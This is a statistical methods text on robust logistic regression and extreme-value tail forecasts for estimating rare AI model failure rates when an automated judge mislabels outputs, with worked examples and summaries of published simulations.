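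The evaluator could add a second distribution for how the judge's false-positive rate varies between prompts. But a high count could then come from either distribution, and how the model attributes it between them would depend on their assumed shapes. Only outside information can show which explanation is right. In this dataset that would take little work, since reading five of the 40 flagged answers should be enough to show whether the prompt elicits real failures or only leads the judge to flag acceptable answers.

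## Robust regression when the failure rate varies across prompts

Logistic regression lets the failure rate vary across prompts. The evaluator describes each prompt by a few features, such as its length, its topic or a classifier's risk score, and assumes that the failure rate follows a smooth curve in those features. A flag on a prompt with a low predicted failure rate is then unexpected, so a robust fit can discount it. This helps if the flag is false and the curve has the right shape. When failures are rare, however, robust fits estimate the rate on safe prompts mainly by extending the curve from risky ones, so they can be less accurate than ordinary maximum likelihood if the curve has the wrong shape.

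### How one label can move a logistic fit

Let π be the probability that an output with features x is a failure. The model is

log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p.

The ratio π/(1 − π) is the odds of failure, written o below. For rare failures the odds and the probability are almost equal. Let y be 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 if it passes it. An evaluator who ignores labelling errors finds the MLE by solving

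Σ (y − π) × x = 0,

with one equation for each feature and one for the intercept, whose "feature" is always 1. The influence of an output is proportional to (y − π) × x. The residual y − π always lies between −1 and 1, but x can be arbitrarily large, so the influence has no bound.

Suppose a single feature x measures how risky a prompt is and has a standard normal distribution across 100,000 prompts, each answered once. If failures are rare, the fitted slope equals the average x of the flagged outputs. With 100 correct flags whose average x is 1, the slope is 1, and the estimated failure rate at x = 3 is 1.2%.

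One false flag at x = −10 lowers the slope to 0.89, a change of about one standard error. A false flag at x = −50, perhaps on a pasted log file that the risk score cannot handle, lowers the slope to 0.50. That single wrong label on an irrelevant prompt cuts the estimated failure rate for dangerous prompts at x = 3 by two thirds, to 0.4%.

The original curve makes a flag at x = 50 almost certain, so a missed failure there does nearly the same damage, while a flag has almost no effect. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) uses the term "good leverage points" for harmless observations like this flag, which have extreme features but labels that agree with the model.

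The influence function only approximates the effect of small changes. The actual slope shrinks towards zero and roughly stays there instead of falling to minus infinity, since a negative slope would make a flag on the extreme prompt likely and so remove its residual. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) calls this implosion. The paper also tested the lasso, a form of regression that drops features with weak effects, on data with 999 irrelevant features. Adding outliers made the one relevant feature hard to distinguish from the noise. An evaluator looking for the features that make prompts dangerous could miss them in the same way.

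Extreme prompts are easy to find and inspect. A judge with a steady false-positive rate causes a problem that is harder to notice, because it spreads false flags across ordinary prompts where real failures are very rare.

### Copas's model of constant mislabelling

Copas (1988), in *Binary regression models for contaminated data*, proposed a model in which a small number of labels are wrong. In its simplest form, every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the features and whatever the true class. The probability of a flag is then

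π_η = η(1 − π) + (1 − η)π.

Hung and colleagues write the likelihood equation for a given η as

Σ w × (y − π_η) × x = 0, with w = (1 − 2η) / [(1 − η + η/o)(1 − η + ηo)].

The weight w is small when the odds are very low or very high, because a surprising label is then likely to be a mistake. For rare failures, w is approximately o/(o + η), which is the share of expected flags that are real. If η is 0.05%, the weight is about 17% for prompts with a failure rate of 0.01%, 67% at a rate of 0.1%, and 95% at a rate of 1%.

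A single η for both kinds of error is unrealistic, since a judge with an FPR of 0.05% could easily miss 10% of failures. This simplification matters little for rare failures, because misses distort the estimate far less than false flags do. Evaluators can also model false flags only, or give the two kinds of error separate rates. *A General Approach for Simulation-based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings* (2020) starts from the ordinary MLE, which ignores the errors, and uses simulation to correct its bias for given false-positive and false-negative rates.

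### Mallows-type weights

A Mallows-type fit, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, multiplies each term of the ordinary equation by a weight that depends only on the features:

Σ w(x) × (y − π) × x = 0.

If the labels are correct and the curve has the right shape, y − π averages zero at every x. Multiplying it by any w(x) keeps that average at zero, so the weights introduce no bias in large samples. If w(x) shrinks at least as fast as |x| grows, the influence of any single output is limited. In the example above, if prompts with |x| > 3 had a weight of 3/|x|, the false flag at x = −50 would lower the slope from 1 to 0.97 instead of 0.50.

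Feature weights do not react to surprising labels on ordinary prompts. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, therefore combined them with a second weight based on the label. The combined equation is

Σ [w_y × (y − π) − a] × w_x × x = 0.

Here w_y is the smaller of 1 and c/|r|, where r = (y − π)/√(π(1 − π)) is the residual in standard deviations and c is a tuning constant. The term a is the average of w_y × (y − π) under the model, and subtracting it keeps the fit unbiased on clean data. The weight w_x limits the effect of extreme features.

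Her simulations used two normally distributed features and samples of up to 100 observations. She flipped 1% to 5% of the labels, moved some features to an extreme value, or did both. With one set of coefficients, flipping labels hardly affected any of the estimators. With another, flipping only 1% of the labels biased the MLE, while the robust fits withstood at least 3%. The fit with both weights did best overall.

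Capping the residual greatly reduces the weight of rare events. At a predicted failure rate of 0.1%, a pass is 0.03 standard deviations from the expected value and a flag is 32. With a typical c between 1 and 2, the method downweights all flags on such a prompt by a factor of at least 15, even the correct ones.

### The dispute over bias in small samples

Copas found that resistant fits, which give less weight to surprising labels, produce larger coefficients than maximum likelihood. Some labels are surprising purely by chance, and discounting them makes the remaining data look more orderly, so the fitted curve becomes steeper. He concluded that resistant fits are much more biased in small samples than maximum likelihood, and that their estimates need to be shrunk. He recommended a bias-corrected version of his mislabelling model instead.

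Carroll and Pederson (1993) replied in *On robustness in the logistic regression model* that the bias depends on the type of resistant fit. Copas had examined a method by Daryl Pregibon. They showed that some Mallows-type estimates have about the same bias as the MLE, and sometimes less. The two findings are compatible because Mallows-type weights ignore the labels, so they don't systematically favour labels that agree with the fitted curve.

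They also proved that Copas's corrected estimate is inconsistent under the ordinary logistic model, meaning that it converges to the wrong coefficients even when every label is correct. The uncorrected version of the model has a similar defect when η is fixed above zero. Suppose three equal groups of prompts have failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the judge makes no mistakes, and the evaluator sets η to 0.05%. The estimated rate for the lowest group is then about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value, because the model treats most of that group's real failures as labelling errors.

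Carroll and Pederson modified the estimator to make it consistent, and the result belongs to the Mallows class. One estimator of this kind keeps Copas's weight w but replaces π_η with π in the residual. The weight depends only on the features and the fitted curve, so the fit is correct when the labels are correct. However, the estimator no longer subtracts the expected false flags. R Documentation's *Consistent Misclassification Estimator* describes a function for such a fit in the R package *robust*.

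Later comparisons disagree about which robust fit is best. Victoria-Feser reports that Carroll and Pederson preferred the optimal B-robust estimator, which has the smallest variance among the consistent, bounded-influence estimators in a broad class. In her own simulations, the Mallows-type fit with both weights was more resistant, and the optimal estimator's standard errors were sometimes very large in samples of 50.

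Small-sample bias can affect even evaluations with many outputs, because it depends more on the number of failures than on the number of outputs. *A General Approach for Simulation-based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings* cites a common rule of thumb that a regression should have at least 10 events (here, failures) per feature. By this rule, 100,000 outputs with 30 failures would support only about three features, even with perfect labels.

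### Density power and γ-logistic regression

The density power fit of Ghosh and Basu uses the same kind of weight here as for counts per prompt. For logistic regression the equation is

Σ [w × (y − π) − b] × x = 0,

where w is π^α for a flag and (1 − π)^α for a pass. The correction b = π(1 − π)[π^α − (1 − π)^α] keeps the fit unbiased on clean data.

The γ-logistic regression of Hung and colleagues uses the γ-divergence, which needs no separate correction. Let Π = o^(γ+1) / (1 + o^(γ+1)), the probability that results from multiplying all the coefficients by γ + 1. The equation is

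Σ w × (y − Π) × x = 0,

where w is Π^(γ/(γ+1)) for a flag and (1 − Π)^(γ/(γ+1)) for a pass. Replacing π with Π does the work of the correction b. Both methods lower the weight only of outputs whose labels disagree with the curve, whereas Copas's weight is also low for correctly labelled outputs at the extremes.

Neither method fully bounds the influence of extreme features. If two large features have opposite effects on the risk and cancel, the fitted probability and the weight are both unremarkable, but x is still large. Limiting each output's contribution to the loss does not solve this. According to *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models* (2019), Croux and Haesbroeck proved in 2003 that a well-known estimator with a bounded loss has an unbounded influence function. Hung and colleagues suggest multiplying their weight by a second weight that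 removes outputs with outlying features.

Ghosh and Basu's proof that their estimator has bounded influence treats the features as fixed. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* points out that with fixed features and labels of 0 or 1, even the MLE has bounded influence. The proof therefore does not show that their estimator has an advantage over the MLE in logistic regression.

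Their efficiency tables also contain an apparent error. For coefficients near zero, the tables give an efficiency of 70.7% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 1. But with such coefficients every fitted probability is close to one half, so every output has the same weight and the fit coincides with the MLE. The efficiency should therefore be about 100%, and Ghosh and Basu's variance formula gives that value. The tabulated figures equal 2^(−α), which suggests that the calculation omitted a factor.

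### What the simulations tested

Hung and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 sets of features from a medical dataset on diabetes among Pima women, which has eight features per person. They generated true outcomes from a logistic curve and then flipped some of them under four settings. In one setting, the error rates depended only on the true class. In another, they rose with the probability of the outcome but were equal for both classes. In the other two, they depended on both the features and the class. The lowest error probability was 5%, and the highest ranged from 5% to 50%. They repeated each setting 500 times.

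With γ = 2 and error probabilities of 5% for one class and 10% for the other, the estimates of coefficients with true values of 1, −1 and 1 averaged 1.01, −1.00 and 1.01. Each estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the bias was very small compared with the noise. The bias was larger for one coefficient with a true value of zero, whose estimates averaged −0.13.

The paper compares the methods by how accurately they classify new, correctly labelled cases. Copas's constant-error model did best when few labels were wrong, with γ-logistic regression close behind. When many labels were wrong, γ-logistic regression did best in all four settings, and beat the density power fit even with an ideally chosen α for that fit. Another method assumed that labelling errors concentrate where both outcomes are about equally likely. That assumption was false in these data, and when many labels were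 wrong, the method sometimes did worse than ordinary logistic regression, which ignores labelling errors.

Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, found much smaller gains. They replaced 5% to 20% of the labels in samples of 400 with labels drawn from a reversed curve. With 20% replaced, γ-logistic regression at γ = 1 classified 80.9% of new cases correctly in one typical setting, compared with 80.8% for the MLE. The largest improvement over the MLE at γ = 1 was 0.13 percentage points.

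Kawashima and Fujisawa (2018), in *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression*, tested more obvious labelling errors. They placed 10% to 40% of the data at extreme feature values where the true curve makes the outcome almost certain, and gave all of these points the opposite label. With 40% of the data mislabelled this way and γ = 1, the version of the γ-divergence that Hung and colleagues use had a mean squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.65 for an alternative version.

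None of these simulations included outcomes rarer than 1%. The average outcome rates were 40% and 72% in Victoria-Feser's work and, before the relabelling, about 50% in Hayashi and Eguchi's contaminated samples. Hung and colleagues and Kawashima and Fujisawa also centred their designs on 50%. The lowest rate was 10%, in Hayashi and Eguchi's separate test of curves with the wrong shape, which had no mislabelling. Classification accuracy is also a poor measure for rare failures, because at a failure rate of 0.1%, a rule that labels every output harmless is 99.9% accurate.

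### The same equation for rare failures

The behaviour of these methods at low failure rates follows from their equations. Consider a group of outputs with the same features, of which the judge flags a share p. In γ-logistic regression with small odds, Π is about o^(γ+1). The weight of a flag is then about o^γ and its residual about 1, while a pass has a weight of about 1 and a residual of about −o^(γ+1). The average contribution of the group is therefore

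p × o^γ − (1 − p) × o^(γ+1) ≈ o^γ × (p − o).

For groups of equal size, the fit solves

Σ o^γ × (p − o) × x = 0.

This is the ordinary likelihood equation with each group weighted by its fitted odds to the power γ. Each pass has almost full weight, but the weighting of flags and the change in the residual together reduce the whole group's contribution. At γ = 1, a group with a failure rate of 1% has about 100 times the weight of one with a rate of 0.01%.

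The other robust fits reduce to nearly the same equation. In the density power fit, the group weight is o^α + o, which is close to o^α when α is below 1 and proportional to o when α equals 1. The advantage that γ-logistic regression had over the density power fit in the simulations therefore disappears when failures are rare, at least for tuning constants up to 1. Victoria-Feser's residual weights give a group weight of about √o, the same as γ-logistic regression with γ = 0.5. All of these methods fit the riskiest prompts closely and rely on the fitted curve for the rest.

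### Three groups of prompts

Suppose three equal groups of prompts have true failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The judge catches every failure and has an FPR of 0.05% in each group, so it flags about 0.06%, 0.15% and 1.05% of outputs. Let the feature x be 0, 1 and 2 in the three groups. The true odds of failure then rise about tenfold with each step in x, so a logistic curve can fit them almost exactly. The flagged rate rises less steeply at the low end, because false flags make up five sixths of the flags in the first group.

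The estimates for the lowest group in a very large sample are as follows. The last two columns compare them with the truth if the judge really has this FPR, and with the truth if instead all of its flags are correct:

| Method | Estimate, lowest group | If the true rate is 0.01% | If the true rate is 0.06% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, no regression | 0.060% | 6 times too high | correct |
| MLE, ignoring errors | 0.037% | 3.7 times too high | 38% too low |
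| Copas's weights with the ordinary residual, η = 0.05% | 0.031% | 3.1 times too high | 49% too low |
| γ or α = 0.5, or Victoria-Feser's residual weights | 0.029% | 2.9 times too high | 51% too low |
| γ or α = 1 | 0.025% | 2.5 times too high | 59% too low |
| γ very large | 0.021% | 2.1 times too high | 64% too low |
| Copas's model, η = 0.05% | 0.010% | correct | 83% too low |

If some of the flags are false, robust regression with γ = 1 lowers the estimate from 0.037% to 0.025%, but no value of γ brings it down to the true 0.01%. As γ grows, the fitted line approaches the line through the observed rates of the two upper groups. A third of the flags in the middle group are also false, so that line is too flat and gives 0.021% for the lowest group.

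The robust fit also barely improves the estimate of the overall failure rate. The true average over the three groups is 0.37%. The MLE gives 0.42%, the same as the average apparent rate, and γ = 1 gives 0.41%. False flags in the riskiest group still count almost fully, because they look like the real failures there.

Copas's model does much better in this case because it subtracts the false flags in every group. It also works fairly well when η is slightly wrong. If the evaluator assumes 0.04% or 0.06% instead of 0.05%, the estimate for the lowest group is about 0.013% or 0.008%. Both are closer to the truth than any of the robust fits. Correcting that group's rate alone would give 0.02% or zero. The curve has a smaller error because it also uses data from the two upper groups.

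The evaluator could estimate η from the flags without gold labels, provided that the logistic curve has the right shape. The curve falls towards zero as prompts become safer, while the observed rate levels off at the FPR. In this example, three observed rates determine the intercept, the slope and η, giving η = 0.05% and a failure rate of 0.01% for the lowest group. With 100,000 outputs per group, the standard error of that failure rate is about 0.004 percentage points.

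### Dependence on the assumed curve

If all the flags are correct, the true rates are 0.06%, 0.15% and 1.05%, and the failure rate really levels off on safe prompts. This could easily happen if some failures, such as random slips, do not depend on the risk score. The labels are the same as before, so the estimates are too. For the lowest group, the MLE is now 38% too low, the estimate with γ = 1 is 59% too low, and the estimate from Copas's model is 83% too low. The methods that removed more false flags in the earlier case have larger errors here because they remove more real failures.

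The curve can also overestimate the failure rate on the safest prompts. Suppose the labels are perfect and the true rates are 0.001%, 0.1% and 1%. The MLE estimates 0.0075% for the lowest group, and the robust fit with γ = 1 estimates 0.0096%. Both are far too high, but the robust fit is again further from the truth because it gives that group less weight.

Maximum likelihood also depends on the assumed logistic curve. Hjort (2026), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, first written in 1990, treats the curve as an approximation and calls the pseudo-true values of the MLE the least false coefficients. Hung and colleagues note that there are no true coefficients when the curve is wrong, and that the target of their method depends on the divergence. For rare failures, raising γ shifts the target towards coefficients that fit risky prompts well. This is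 reasonable if the evaluator mainly wants to know the failure rate on those prompts, but not if most of the traffic is safe and the evaluator wants to know the failure rate on the safe prompts.

Robust regression loses a modest amount of precision when the labels are correct and the failure rates follow the curve. With true rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% and no labelling errors, γ = 1 has an efficiency of about 76% relative to maximum likelihood for estimating the logarithm of the lowest group's rate. With 100,000 outputs per group, the relative standard error of that rate is about 20%, compared with 17% for maximum likelihood. A wrong curve can cause a bias much larger than this loss of precision.

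### The conditions for a small bias

Hung and colleagues give a condition under which mislabelling has little effect on γ-logistic regression with a large γ. False flags must be negligible on prompts where the true failure probability is above one half, and misses must be negligible on prompts where it is below one half. Both kinds of error then produce labels that are unlikely under the curve, so the fit can give them little weight.

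If no prompt has a failure probability above one half, as may happen when failures are rare, the condition on false flags holds. Yet in the three-group example, false flags more than double the estimate for the lowest group. The condition concerns the absolute size of the bias term in the fitting criterion. False flags have weight o^γ, so they contribute very little to the criterion, but real failures on the same prompts have the same weight. In the lowest group, false flags contribute five times as much as real failures at every γ.

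Kawashima and Fujisawa replaced the requirement that γ be large with the assumption that erroneous labels have a probability near zero under the model. Their simulated errors easily meet this condition. At the centre of the contaminated points, the recorded label has a probability of about 4 in 10^18 under the true curve, so a correct label of that kind would practically never occur there. A false flag on a prompt with a failure rate of 0.01% also has a low probability under the model, but correct flags occur on such prompts too. When the FPR is 0.05%, one flag in six is correct.

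Hung and colleagues also state that a large γ gives a consistent estimate whenever false flags and misses are equally likely at each x, whatever the pattern of errors. The three-group example contradicts this. If the judge also misses 0.05% of failures, the errors are symmetric, but the estimate for the lowest group still approaches 0.021% instead of 0.01% as γ grows. In the limit, the fitting criterion only counts the outputs whose recorded label has a probability above 50% under the curve. This count is the same for every curve that keeps all three groups below 50%, so a rate of 0.01% fits no better than a rate of 0.02%.

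The same difficulty affects their method for finding mislabelled cases. The method simulates new labels from the fitted curve and marks a case as suspect if a weight as low as its own occurs in fewer than 1% of the simulations. For a flagged output, that share is its fitted failure probability, so the method marks every flag on a prompt with a fitted failure rate below 1%. With 100,000 outputs per group in the example, it would mark all 210 flags in the two lower groups, although 110 of them are real failures. It would mark none of the roughly 50 false flags in the highest group.

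### Choosing the tuning constant

Hung and colleagues proposed and tested a data-driven rule for choosing the tuning constant γ in binary regression, although *Robust inference in inflated beta regression* (2026), which offers its own data-driven choice, reports no earlier study of one. Their rule picks the γ whose fitted probabilities are, on average, closest to 0 or 1 by a particular measure. In their simulations, the chosen γ was somewhat higher than the ideal value, averaging 1.26 against 0.97 at the lowest error rate in the first setting, but the loss of accuracy was small.

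For rare failures, fitted probabilities get closer to 0 as the estimated failure rates fall, so the rule favours low estimates. In the three-group example, its score improves steadily as γ increases, so it would select the largest candidate γ. It would do this even if every flag were correct, and the estimate for the group with the lowest failure rate would then be about a third of the true rate.

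## Robust estimates of the most dangerous prompts

Robust regression fits the riskiest prompts closely and extrapolates to the safe ones. Forecasts of a model's worst behaviour after release extrapolate in the other direction, from the riskiest prompts in a test to riskier ones that nobody has tried. They usually rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large values. These forecasts can depend on as few as ten prompts, so one misjudged prompt can change them completely. A robust fit removes most of that error. But if a prompt that looks misjudged really is dangerous, the robust forecast for the worst prompt can be lower than the failure rate of a prompt the evaluator has already found.

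### Why a few prompts carry most of the risk

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 50%, and all the others have a probability of one in a million. A million different prompts then produce about 51 failures, of which 50 come from the 100 dangerous prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones.

Small changes in wording can turn a safe prompt into a dangerous one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The researchers estimated such small probabilities by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting its outputs.

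Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast three quantities for a deployment of n prompts:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%;
- the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once.

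The aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. The other two quantities depend entirely on the most dangerous prompts.

### The Gumbel-tail method

The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It has five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
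2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability of 1% has a score of −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is 0.1% for the top prompt and 1% for the tenth.
4. Fit the straight line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
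5. Extend the line. The worst of n prompts has an S of about 1/n, so its score is about −(log n + b)/a. Convert this score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Extreme value theory explains why the line is straight. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Log S is nearly linear at high scores for one of these, the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores belong to this type.

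For example, suppose the ten highest elicitation probabilities among 1,000 test prompts are 1%, 0.55%, 0.37%, 0.28%, 0.22%, 0.18%, 0.15%, 0.13%, 0.11% and 0.10%. These lie on a line with a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. For 100,000 prompts, the line forecasts a score of −0.72, which is an elicitation probability of 13%, thirteen times the highest in the test.

Even without judge errors, ten points determine the slope only roughly. The maximum likelihood estimate of how fast scores rise along the line has a relative standard error of about a third. Shifting this estimate by one standard error in either direction changes the forecast to about 5% or 26%.

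### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. In a second set of experiments, they measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts.

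The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and uses its upper tail. The table gives average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
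| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For dangerous substances, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts and the log-normal method in 72%. The log-normal curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones. The Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

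An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but the method was usually more accurate than that. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

These experiments mostly did not use judges. Jones and colleagues computed the exact probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. This takes little compute and avoids labelling errors, but it doesn't count the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller experiment, they sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times per prompt and counted the answers that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, and in three cases out of four they correctly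 predicted whether that risk would exceed 50%. A keyword search is itself a crude judge, since it also flags a refusal that mentions the keyword as a warning.

Angell and colleagues used a real judge and a simpler forecast. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests as the test, and the forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70%. However, the same judge defined harm in both parts, so the match shows only that they could forecast the judge's verdicts. A random split would also put rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the new prompts would resemble the test prompts more closely than prompts in a real deployment would.

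One misjudged prompt would also greatly change this forecast. If a single harmless prompt among the roughly 2,300 in the test appeared to have an elicitation probability of 50%, the formula would give a 90% chance that at least one of the 5,400 others reaches that level.

### A constant false-positive rate

The judge in the running example has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%. For a prompt with elicitation probability p, it flags 0.5% + 0.895p of the answers. Prompts with true probabilities of zero, one in a million and one in 10,000 therefore all appear to have a probability of about 0.5%.

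The ten prompts in the Gumbel-tail example, whose true failure rates range from 0.10% to 1%, now appear to range from 0.59% to 1.4%. Their scores lie closer together, so the fitted line is steeper, with a = −12.5 instead of −5.68. The forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts drops from 13% to 5%. False positives cause this underestimate even though they raise the estimated average failure rate almost sixfold.

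An evaluator who knew the FPR exactly could subtract it from each prompt's apparent probability before computing the scores, but would also need to sample each prompt often enough to measure that probability precisely. With 100 answers per prompt, about 14 of 1,000 harmless prompts would get three or more false flags by chance, while the most dangerous prompt in the example would get three or more flags only 16% of the time. Most of the top ten would therefore be harmless prompts, and the line would reflect the judge's random errors.

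### One misjudged prompt among the top ten

Clustered errors affect the line differently. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes on the ten dangerous prompts but mislabels half the answers to one harmless prompt. That prompt then ranks first, with an apparent elicitation probability of 50%. The dangerous prompts each move down one place, and the 0.10% prompt drops out of the top ten.

The false point strongly affects the least-squares fit because it lies far from the others along the score axis. It pulls the line so close that its residual is only 0.20, while the correctly judged prompt in second place has a residual of 0.79. A robust fit that only limits large residuals would therefore barely reduce the false point's influence. Extreme features are dangerous in logistic regression for the same reason.

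The Theil–Sen line avoids this by using the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Only nine of the 45 pairs include the false point. Another robust method fits the tail by minimizing the density power divergence. If the tail is a straight line, the amounts by which the top nine scores exceed the tenth follow an exponential distribution. Maximum likelihood sets the scale of that distribution to the average excess, while the density power fit gives less weight to implausibly large excesses.

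All four fits use the same ten apparent probabilities. The last two rows give the true values under the two possible explanations of the top prompt:

| Fit | Worst of 100,000 prompts | Share of prompts at 50% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 99.5% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Maximum likelihood | 63% | 1 in 35,000 |
| Theil–Sen line | 24% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Density power divergence, α = 0.5 | 17% | 1 in 14 million |
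| Truth if the top prompt is a judge error | 13% | 1 in 47 million |
| Truth if the top prompt is real | 50% or more | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the top prompt is a judge error, the robust fits are far better. They still overestimate somewhat, because the false prompt moves every other prompt down one place in the ranking, which makes prompts at each level of danger look more common than they are.

If the top prompt's failure rate is real, the robust forecasts are wrong. The evaluator has found one prompt with a 50% failure rate among 1,000, so 100,000 prompts from the same source would contain around 100 like it. The Theil–Sen line puts the worst of the 100,000 at only 24%. The labels are the same whether the high rate is real or comes from mislabelling, so the robust fit discounts the prompt either way, as in the earlier example of 200 prompts with one heavily flagged prompt.

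Robust lines can also tolerate only a limited number of errors by the judge. The Theil–Sen line tolerates two false points among ten but not three, because with three, fewer than half of the pairs are free of false points. In the earlier case of clustered errors, the judge flagged every answer to five of 1,000 harmless prompts. Those five would be the top five of the ten points. Their scores would also be infinite, because −log(−log p) diverges at p = 1, so the evaluator would have to adjust them to compute even the least-squares line.

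### The generalised Pareto distribution

The Gumbel-tail method fixes the type of tail in advance. A more general approach lets the data determine it. Choose a high threshold and look at the excesses, meaning the amounts by which values exceed it. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an excess larger than y is

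(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how large the excesses typically are. The shape parameter ξ describes how quickly larger ones become rare:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like a power of y, so enormous values remain possible.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), the exponential distribution behind the straight line of the Gumbel-tail method.
- If ξ is negative, the excesses have an upper limit at −σ/ξ.

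The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is sensitive to single extreme values. With z = y/σ, the derivative of an observation's log-likelihood with respect to ξ is

log(1 + ξz)/ξ² − [(ξ + 1)/ξ] × z/(1 + ξz).

For positive ξ, the second term levels off as z grows, but the first keeps growing like the logarithm of z, so the influence of one observation is unbounded. With a shape of 0.7, a scale of 1 and 100 excesses, adding contamination equal to one observation at 1,000 raises the estimated shape by about 0.26. The forecast changes far more than the shape because ξ enters the formula as an exponent.

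### Bounded-influence fits of the tail

Statisticians have proposed several robust alternatives, mostly for insurance losses and natural extremes. *Robust estimation of extremes* (Dupuis and Field, 1998) deals with the related distribution of the maximum. *Robust estimation of the generalized Pareto distribution* (Peng and Welsh, 2001) adapts the method of medians, which He and Fung had applied to lifetime data, to the generalised Pareto distribution. This version finds the shape and scale at which the sample medians of the two log-likelihood derivatives equal their medians under the model.

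*Robust and efficient estimation for the generalized Pareto distribution* (Juárez and Schucany, 2004) applied the density power divergence to the same problem. The fit in the table above is this method with ξ fixed at zero. Its efficiency on clean data is about 97% at α = 0.1 and 68% at α = 0.5. *Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (Guesmia, Necir and Meraghni, 2025) extended the approach to data in which some values are known only to exceed a limit.

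Ruckdeschel and Horbenko (2010), in *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models*, compared many of these estimators on 10,000 simulated samples of 40 excesses, with a true shape of 0.7 and scale of 1. They then replaced an average of 7.9% of the observations with the value most damaging to each estimator, which was 10 billion for most estimators but about 1.5 for the method of medians.

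The table converts their results to ordinary units. Bias and error combine the shape and the scale, and the efficiencies are for large, clean samples:

| Estimator | Efficiency | Bias, clean | Root-mean-square error, clean | Bias, contaminated | Root-mean-square error, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 100% | 0.09 | 0.44 | 62 | about 600 |
| Maximum likelihood without the largest values | 90% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 79 |
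| Method of medians | 36% | 1.4 | 50 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| Minimum distance | 64% | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Radius-minimax | 68% | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The radius-minimax estimator limits how far any one observation can move the estimates, and sets that limit to give the best guaranteed efficiency when the amount of contamination is unknown. One observation in 100 can move the shape and scale estimates by no more than about 0.044. The estimator loses little efficiency on clean data and stays usable on contaminated data. The minimum-distance estimator, which matches the fitted cumulative distribution to the observed one, does nearly as well.

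Dropping the largest values works badly because it makes the tail look lighter than it is, even when every observation is correct. The 90% efficiency in the table ignores this bias. An evaluator who discarded the top few prompts as probable judge errors would introduce the same bias. In small clean samples, the equations for the method of medians had no usable solution about 10% of the time, and some of the solutions found were extremely far off.

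An estimator can also be highly efficient on clean data but protect poorly against contamination. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko examined an older bounded-influence estimator, tuned to lose only 5% of its efficiency on clean data. Its worst-case efficiency across all levels of contamination was 14%, compared with 68% for the radius-minimax estimator.

A misjudged prompt is harder to recognise as an error than a loss of 10 billion when typical losses are near 1. Elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, and a real prompt can have any value up to that limit.

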